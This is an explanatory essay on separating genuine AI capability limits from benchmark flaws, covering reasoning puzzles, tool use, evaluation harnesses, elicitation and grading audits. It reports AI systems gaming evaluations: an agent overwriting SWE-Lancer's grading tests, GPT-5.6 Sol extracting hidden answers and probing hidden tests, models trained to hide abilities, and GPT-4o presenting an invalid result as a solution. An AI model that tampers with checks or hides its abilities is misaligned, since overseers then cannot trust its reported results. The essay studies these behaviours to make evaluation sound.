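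Khan and colleagues then gave both models 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o decided that a full search was infeasible, wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty strategy, and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty strategy, but it simulated the crossings, found the error, and switched to moving each pair together, which worked. Khan and colleagues see a hierarchy between models that can only execute a plan and models that can also revise it.

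The difference between the two models appears in only one pair of logs. The puzzle is also easier than its size suggests. Moving people in couples repeats a two-step pattern and takes only 37 crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with this boat and no code in the retest by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. A full search is in fact feasible if the program counts the actors and agents on each bank instead of tracking them by name, which leaves at most 882 combinations. Neither model seems to have found this method.

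"Execution" is also a poor description of the original failure. The difficulty of River Crossing is finding the crossings, not writing out a long list of them. o4-mini failed to find a solution and wrongly concluded from its incomplete search that none existed. That is a reasoning error in the ordinary sense, and it remains one even if the model can avoid it when given a program that searches completely.

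### Is carrying out a procedure part of reasoning?

Shojaee and colleagues write in their revised paper that they didn't allow tools because they wanted to assess how models understand a problem, explore solutions and execute logical steps, not whether they reach the right answer. They compare the models to a student who objects to integrating by hand in a mathematics exam because software can do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They argue that tools make AI systems more useful and raise their benchmark scores, but do not improve their reasoning.

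The comparison works better for the short puzzles than for the long ones. River Crossing with three pairs is like an exam with a few integrals, which tests understanding. Hanoi with ten disks, which takes at least 1,023 moves, is more like an exam that mostly tests care, with 1,023 integrals and a failing grade for a single mistake.

Apple's researchers also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, so well that people outside the room think the person understands the language. The researchers take this to show that someone can use tools effectively without comprehension. But the person in the room also executes a long procedure without error, as the Hanoi test requires. If the thought experiment is right, flawless execution isn't evidence of understanding either.

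Their most testable argument is that a model that can't reliably perform sequential steps on its own can't be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. This fails for Hanoi, because a program doesn't get longer when it has more steps to perform, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct Hanoi programs in every run. The argument holds up better on River Crossing, where three of the four models that Song and colleagues tested failed both with and without Python. Tests with tools can therefore distinguish between models. Apple's researchers were right that tool use would reveal little about Hanoi, where every model succeeds with tools, but wrong to extend this to all four puzzles.

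Some later evidence favours Apple's side. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised models' final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that the models often relied too heavily on the tools' output and wrote shallower reasoning than they did without tools. Their reasoning also became less coherent as they called tools more often. Shallower reasoning may be harmless, since a student with a calculator also writes fewer lines, but less coherent reasoning is harder to excuse.

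Marcus, who wants a general intelligence to be as reliable as a computer, accepts that models can write Python to make up for their weaknesses but adds that "even this is not reliable". Song and colleagues' results partly support him, since DeepSeek-V3's programs for Blocks World worked in only one run out of five. On Hanoi, however, a model with Python meets that standard and does what he expects of an introductory programming student.

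Lawrence Chan, the METR researcher who reran the Hanoi test, says he would write a script rather than list a thousand moves himself. Chat products already give models a way to run code, so he sees no reason to judge the model without it. Others held this view before the dispute. A paper called "Tools Are All You Need", in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), argues that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true artificial intelligence. The paper holds that language models already provide fast, intuitive thinking, so the remaining question is whether slow, deliberate thinking should take place in the model or in a tool.

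When we judge a model together with its tools, how much credit the model deserves for a success depends on what the tools contain. If a model called a ready-made Hanoi solver, its success would show only that it can find the right program. A Python interpreter contains nothing about disks or pegs, so the model has to supply everything specific to the puzzle.

It also matters whether the model used the tool's output. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined this for six models on five image benchmarks by intervening at various points in the models' runs. Some models called tools without using the results, and others used the results but planned their calls badly. A minority of runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, so a higher average score with tools doesn't show that a model generally uses them well.

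Goedecke thinks that past some length the puzzles measure patience, since models that decline to list hundreds of moves can easily write Python to generate them. He suggests that people who mock these models try writing out the ten-disk solution by hand. Impatience would explain why asking for a program works so well on Hanoi, but not why models fail at River Crossing. In Khan and colleagues' test, o4-mini didn't lack patience, since it reasoned at length before giving its wrong verdict.

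Perfect execution can't be enough for reasoning, because a Python interpreter has it and few people would say that it reasons. But some reliable execution seems necessary. Someone who can't follow one rule through eleven crossings will probably also have trouble checking an argument with eleven steps. So it matters how long a procedure has to be before the model fails. A model that goes wrong somewhere in 255 Hanoi moves may still reason well about most problems that people solve in their heads. Failing at eleven crossings is more serious, so River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's conclusion than the Hanoi result, which got most of the attention.

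### Famous puzzles and unfamiliar ones

A correct Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence of understanding. Song and colleagues describe the puzzle as a common beginner programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from its training data without being able to work out the solution itself.

A simple control would ban moves between the first and third pegs. The largest disk must then stop at the middle peg, so the smaller disks must make three trips instead of two. The shortest solution for N disks takes 3^N − 1 moves, which is 242 for five disks instead of 31. The standard program breaks the new rule on its first or second move, so a model that recited it would fail. Mathematicians know this variant too, so a stronger test would use unpublished rules.

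Apple's researchers accept the principle. They write that tool use becomes valuable when the code that solves a problem is unknown and the model has to develop it. A working program for such a problem would be evidence that the model understood the rules, and both sides could agree on what success meant.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this test. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played in September 2026 when it could run its own code during the games. The model wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

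This is much better evidence of understanding than a Hanoi program, because the model had to infer the rules it put into the code. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter, so these runs measure the model and its tools together and are not a fair comparison with people. That matters for a claim that Astra is better than people at the games, but not for whether it worked out the rules.

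### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a score can depend on the harness, even without outside tools. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long. The scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so they are not the percentage of games it solved.

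| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses is 36 to 81 points. It is largest at low effort, where Astra did worse in the Standard harness than it did with no reasoning effort. The effort setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness.

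OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained a similar gap in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

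ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness measures how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing between two companies' models needs the Standard score, while someone who wants to know whether Astra can learn these games needs the Provider Adapter score.

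The higher score is the relevant one for judging a claimed limit. The adapter only gives Astra access to its own earlier reasoning, not a solver or information about the games. A person who forgot every thought between moves and had only a notebook would also play worse, and few people would take that as a measure of how well the person can reason. The 62.7% still reflects a real weakness, since Astra's notes didn't preserve enough of what it had worked out. But it would have been wrong to claim, when ARC Prize published both scores, that the games were beyond the model.

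Astra's lower score, 62.7% in the Standard harness, is still needed for comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was about eight times Sol's.

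## How can a real limit be told from a flaw in the test?

An evaluator can tell a real limit from a flaw in the test by changing one suspected cause at a time and checking whether the failure goes away. For example, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses and found that its scores differed by at least 36 points at every effort setting. One control is rarely enough, because each can mislead in its own way. Most published benchmarks include few controls.

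In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of it, 32.4% compared the models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately.

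*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for tests of AI agents. A model should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should record a success if and only if the model completed the task. If a test breaks either condition, a capable model may fail or an incapable one may pass, making claims of a limit or of success unreliable. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

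### Checks that need no new model runs

The first check is to run a solver on every item and put its answers through the grader. If an item has no solution, as with the six-pair River Crossing puzzles, every failure on it is an artifact of the test. If the solver succeeds and the grader accepts its answer, the item can be passed. Zhu and colleagues also advise looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents consistently fail a task that looks easy, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

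A solver's success can be misleading if it uses information that the model doesn't have. The maintainers' fix passes every SWE-bench test, including tests that require a name the task never mentions, so the evaluator should write the reference solution from the prompt alone. Solutions can also stop working. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate holds only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13, so the true loss was probably smaller.

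The evaluator should then compute how many tokens a complete answer takes, including every copy that the prompt asks for, and compare the total with the output limit. If the answer doesn't fit, a failure at that size is an artifact of the test. If it fits many times over, the limit is an unlikely cause, but a model's working can be much longer than its answer, so the evaluator should also check whether the failed replies end at the limit. The count should come from the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because different tokenizers give different counts. Shojaee and colleagues used one of OpenAI's tokenizers for every model's reasoning, which did no harm because they only needed relative positions within each text.

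Failed replies can be right answers marked wrong, replies cut off at the length limit, replies that gave up, or attempts that worked through the problem and made a mistake. Reading all of them, or a random sample, shows how many fall into each group. Only the last group is direct evidence about ability. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether errors correlate with something other than the ability under test. If failures cluster on items with long instructions, for example, the benchmark partly tests instruction following.

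Reading replies has limits, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and developers often hide that reasoning. On hard puzzles in Apple's study, reasoning tokens dropped most sharply for OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning outsiders could not read. The drop was less sharp for the two models whose transcripts the researchers could examine.

For long procedures with all-or-nothing scoring, the evaluator can also compare where the first error occurs in each attempt with what a constant error rate per step predicts. If the average position of the first error stays about the same at every problem size, and the success rate at one size predicts the rate at the next, a constant error rate is enough to explain the collapse. If the first error comes much earlier past a certain size, something else changed at that size.

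In Apple's study, ordinary models sometimes got further on the largest puzzles before their first error than reasoning models did. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a fundamental weakness in applying an algorithm consistently. But a reasoning model that skips the working and guesses a list of moves would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### Changing one part of the test

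Changing the answer format leaves the problem itself unchanged. If the score then rises a lot, the old format was lowering it. If the score stays low in several formats, the format is probably not the cause. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured formats such as JSON, a notation for data. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, which helps to distinguish a model that can't produce the format from one that can't solve the problem.

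A new format can also change what the test measures. A model that writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi no longer has to carry out the moves. Bean and colleagues suggest that GSM8K, the set of school word problems, could accept a mathematical expression as the answer and let the grader calculate it. This would suit a test of reasoning but hide a weakness in arithmetic.

Asking for the answer in parts shortens each reply. If the model then succeeds, the length of the reply was the obstacle. If it still fails at the same problem size, the difficulty is probably in the task, as it seemed to be when Gemini 2.5 Pro began failing at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But mistakes still add up over many requests, and working out where to resume can be harder than continuing, so the evaluator needs to compare the result with the same model's score when it gives the whole answer at once.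 Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had no such score, though they planned to test more models and run more trials.

Giving a model the method for solving a puzzle helps to show whether it failed because it didn't know the method or because it couldn't carry it out. If its score rises, the model can follow the method but had failed to find it. That may still be a real limit if the test is meant to measure problem solving. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may already have known the method. A test that changed the puzzle's rules and supplied a method with few decisions to make would be clearer than one using the familiar Hanoi procedure or the backtracking search that Apple supplied for Checker Jumping.

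Researchers can disguise a test by replacing familiar names with meaningless ones and keeping the rules the same. If a model passes the disguised version but fails the familiar one, the familiar wording was misleading it. If it scores lower on the disguised version, it may have relied on remembered solutions, as critics suspected of GPT-4 in Blocksworld. But a lower score doesn't prove that it did, because the model must also keep track of what each new name means. Asking the model simple questions about the new names would show how much of the difficulty comes from the names alone.

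### People, prompts and newer models

A human comparison is fair if people get the same instructions, examples, answer format and time as the model, and the same grader marks both sets of answers. If most people fail an item, it may be faulty, or hard for anyone. If most pass, the instructions are probably clear enough. Unequal conditions can bias the comparison toward either side. In one case, people practised on nested sentences and the models did not.

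The time limit matters as much as the instructions. Writing out the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi at five seconds a move takes about 85 minutes, so people given ten minutes would all fail, whatever their ability. Comparisons with people are often missing even from careful work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve machine-learning methods on scientific benchmarks, lists the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap against Zhu and colleagues' checklist.

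Trying several prompts tests whether the first one was hiding an ability. The evaluator should choose the best prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. If a model's true success rate is 50% with each of ten prompts, and the results are independent, the best score on 100 items will be about 58% on average through luck alone. A gain that holds up on new items is evidence that the original prompt was at fault. If the score stays low, the evidence for a limit is stronger when the prompts vary widely than when they are five rewordings of a bare question.

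Evaluators rarely know how much ability a model has, so they can't easily tell whether their elicitation has found all of it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. In a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training recovered the most thoroughly hidden ability.

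These experiments show that a model can fail many prompts and still have the ability. The results may not fully apply to ordinary failures, because an ability that researchers have hidden by training could be easier or harder to recover than one that a model doesn't use well. Training can also teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one, so recovery after a handful of examples is good evidence that the ability was already there, but improvement after thousands is not.

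Rerunning the test on newer models checks claims about a whole kind of model. If a newer model passes the unchanged test, the claim was too broad. The older model's failure may still have been real, as GPT-4's mostly was in Blocksworld. If newer models fail too, the cause could be a lasting limit or a flaw in the test that affects them all.

A newer model's training data may also include the test. To guard against this, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text for finding and filtering out copies of the benchmark.

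### What a score of zero allows

A score of zero doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it will fail all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p, called a one-sided 95% bound, is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could still be up to |
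|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For Apple's puzzles, 25 failures at one size put an upper bound of 11% on the success rate, or 13% if the format filter left only 22 replies. If puzzles never get easier as they grow, 25 failures at each of three consecutive sizes lower the bound to about 4% for the largest size, but it remains 11% for the smallest.

An 11% success rate is far too low for someone who needs a reliable answer, but it shows that the model can do the task. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which the highest scores over repeated trials came from replies the model was unlikely to give, so the model could complete the tasks but usually would not.

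Controls need enough attempts too. Suppose that a model fails all 25 attempts on the original test, and a repair raises its true success rate to 20%. The model must succeed at least five times in 25 attempts on the repaired test before Fisher's exact test (one-sided, at the 5% level) finds a significant difference. About 42% of the time, it will succeed fewer than five times, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the repair made no difference.

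### The controls applied to ten disks

The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi is a useful case because the accuracy of every model Apple tested had collapsed by that size, but the full solution fits within the output limit. The table shows the results of each control and the gaps that remain.

| Control | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the item solvable | The shortest solution has 1,023 moves | The item is sound |
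| Compare answer length with the output limit | One full list takes about 10,000 of 64,000 tokens | The limit did not force the failure |
| Read the failed replies | DeepSeek-R1 gave up on listing the moves in Goedecke's run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed in Chan's | Early stopping explains some failures, but there is no published count |
| Vary the answer format | All four models in Song and colleagues' test succeeded with Python at 9, 11 and 13 disks; no known run with a shorter notation for moves | The models know the method |
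| Ask for the answer in parts | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed for Dellibarda Varela and colleagues; a system with voting solved 20 disks | Long replies are not the only obstacle, and voting can overcome the errors |
| Supply the method | No improvement for Shojaee and colleagues | The models execute badly, or already knew the method |
| Disguise the surface | A later study used random disk labels, but on other models | Unknown for Apple's models |
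| Compare first errors with a constant rate | First error typically near move 100 | Steady slips fit DeepSeek-R1 but not Claude |
| Give people the same task | No known run | Unknown |
| Choose among prompts on separate items | No known run | Unknown |
| Rerun on newer models | Newer models' scores still fell on large puzzles, but there is no matching ten-disk test | Unknown at this size |

A score of zero at ten disks means something different for each model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about one wrong move in 150. At that rate it would solve a ten-disk puzzle about once in a thousand attempts, so failing every ten-disk attempt adds no information beyond its eight-disk score.

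Claude's score at seven disks predicts a success rate of about 17% at ten. A model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts only about 1% of the time, so Claude's score of zero at ten disks needs another explanation. Chan observed that Claude stops working through the moves at nine disks and above, which fits that score.

With ten disks, Claude had just enough room to work carefully. The two full lists that Apple's prompt required take about 20,000 tokens, which leaves about 43 tokens per move for other working. Writing down the positions of all ten disks takes perhaps 30 tokens, so a model could do it after every move. With 11 disks, only about 11 tokens per move would remain, which is too few.

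The most useful missing control would be a prompt that makes the model keep working through the moves. An evaluator could develop it on puzzles with six or seven disks, test it on ten, and count how many replies work through the moves. If those replies still go wrong near move 100, the models can't carry out the procedure reliably. If they get much further, the original scores of zero were partly due to the models stopping early.

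### Repairs that hide a limit

A repair can also go too far and let a model pass without the ability. To guard against this, the evaluator can run a solver known to lack the ability and check that it fails. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench (TauBench), the customer service test that counted empty replies as successes. On its airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. For requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, the grader checked only that the booking stayed the same.

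Of the six main faults that Zhu and colleagues measured, five raised scores and one lowered them. An audit that looks only for unfair failures can therefore leave large errors in place. The count doesn't show that most benchmark faults raise scores, since a do-nothing agent, which can expose inflated scores, is much easier to build than a correct solver for every task, which can expose unfair failures.

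Tools and file access can make a test more realistic, but they can also expose its answers or grading tests. SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password. By replacing the tests with one that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

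*Automating ML for Science* closed shortcuts that its pilot runs had exposed. It kept the agent being tested away from the final test data, had a separate agent calculate the score with standard code, and used another agent to look for attempts to game the evaluation. It checked that auditing agent against human judgement, which matters because an audit can miss exploits or flag honest work.

A prompt that supplies the method or tells a model what to look for can do part of the task. The evaluator can test a new prompt on items where its hint is wrong or useless. For example, supplied opening words helped Claude 2.1 find a sentence in a long document, so the evaluator could test them on documents with no relevant sentence. If the model makes more errors there than it did with the old prompt, the new prompt has reduced errors on some items and added them on others.

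**Easier substitute items.** Removing faulty items is usually safe, but replacing them can make the test easier. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and an audit finds that 20 of the tasks it failed were impossible, it has passed 75% of the 80 sound tasks. If the evaluator then adds 20 new tasks and the model passes 19, its score rises to 79% because of the new tasks. Reporting the score on the 80 unchanged tasks alongside the new total would show this. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' River Crossing test with 100 pairs has the same problem, because the larger boat that made it solvable also removed most of the planning.

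Benchmarks designed for reliable grading can also end up testing easier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work, and so overstate what models can do outside the test. His evidence includes data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. That work also differs from the benchmarks in other ways, such as how people choose which tasks to give a model, so automatic marking may not be the only cause of the gap between test results and performance at work.

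METR has begun to add tasks that are harder to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported its new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on human judgement, which is less consistent than a program, but leaving such tasks out would hide a weakness that automatic marking can't detect.

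### Three time horizons for one model

When a model cheats, avoiding false failures conflicts with avoiding false successes. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

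| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The 11.3-hour figure may be too low because it counts cheating as failure, and the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. The 270-hour figure is probably much too high as a measure of programming ability, since counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test.

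Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. It could also bias the result. If the model cheated mostly on tasks that it found difficult, the remaining attempts would make it look better than it was. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

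METR believes that instructions and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so prompts may change the result. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told the trade publication IT Brew that an instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. The centre's CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The choice between the three ways of counting could therefore change some models' scores much more than others, and even their ranking.

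METR (2026) revised its tasks five months before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, changing or removing some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. The model still found ways around the tests, so a check that works for one generation of models may miss exploits that the next one finds. To get a better estimate, METR would have to close those exploits and rerun the same long tasks, including every one on which the model cheated.
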